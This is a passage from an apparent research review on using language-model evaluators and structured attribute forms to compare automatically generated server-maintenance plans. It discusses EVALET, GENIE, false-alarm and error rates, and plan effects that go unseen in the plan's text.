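*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies a similar idea to any criterion the user chooses. A language model finds the parts of an output that bear on the criterion, labels what each part does and rates it as good or bad. The tool then groups similar labels from different outputs. For example, if the criterion is whether an explanation of the immune system suits a young child, the tool can group cells that shoot "microscopic guns" with cells that move like tanks, under the label of war imagery.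 An administrator could use the criterion "could this lose data?" to compare the steps that delete or overwrite something.

Ten people who had worked with language models used both the tool and a version that gave only overall scores and explanations. With the tool's labelled parts, they found 48 per cent more cases where the automatic evaluation was inconsistent or disagreed with their own judgement. The study tested how well people can check evaluations, so it does not show that they would choose better plans.

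### Where the attributes can fail

A language model will sometimes fill in the form incorrectly. In a test on passages where people had marked the errors, the method from Kim and colleagues found 90 per cent of the marked sentences, but people had marked only 61 per cent of the sentences it flagged. Farag and colleagues found a similar tendency towards false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro caught nearly every unsafe action but also called 23 per cent of the safe ones unsafe.

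Under the matching rule, most such errors cause false splits. Suppose each of the four questions has two possible answers, and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently. Two plans that should match would have different forms about 33 per cent of the time, because an error on any question can separate them. Two plans that truly differ on one question would match by mistake only about 7 per cent of the time. Adding questions would separate more matching plans, so a long form could fill the short list with repeats. Repeats are still better than false matches when a mistake could destroy data.

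Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. If the model always treats archives as working, it will give the same answer for plans that check the archive and plans that don't, and sampling more plans will not reveal the mistake. The developer should therefore test the form on pairs of plans that differ in one dangerous way, including pairs where a step is missing or out of order.

The form can also leave out an important question. One archive plan might copy the records to the company's own backup server, while another sends them to an outside service. Both keep a tested copy, but the second could expose private data. If the form has no question about who can read the copy, the two plans may end up in the same group. Rating the group by its worst member helps here only if the judge considers privacy.

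As a partial remedy, *GENIE* suggests letting a model propose the features. The researchers asked a model ten times which features matter in creative writing and grouped its answers. The resulting list was close to one that literary researchers had made. A developer could likewise ask a model which differences between server plans might change an administrator's choice. This is harder when the plans are for an unfamiliar system, because the model and the developer may both be unaware of its particular dangers.

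Kim and colleagues found another weakness in scores that count good and bad parts equally, because one serious problem can matter more than several minor ones. Their tool also flagged sentences in an answer about how to pop a balloon as harmful, though they were harmless in context. They acknowledge that clustering the labels by embeddings can separate similar ideas or join different ones, so they had a language model correct some of the groups. A developer who embeds free-text answers to the form would have the same problem. Fixed answers such as "yes", "no" and "unknown" avoid it.

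Some of a plan's effects never appear in its text. One plan may be to archive the records to a folder, with no mention that the folder is on the same full disk. Another may be to compress logs that a billing program needs to read. In one hazard from Farag and colleagues, a bowl that goes into the microwave already has a metal spoon in it, but the instruction to heat the bowl is the same with or without the spoon.

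To find such effects, the software needs information about the server as well as the plan. It could give the language model a list of disks, programs and permissions, or run each plan on a copy of the server and record what changes. A trial run can still miss rare failures. If the software can do neither, the form should list these effects as unknown, so the administrator knows what to check before approving the plan.
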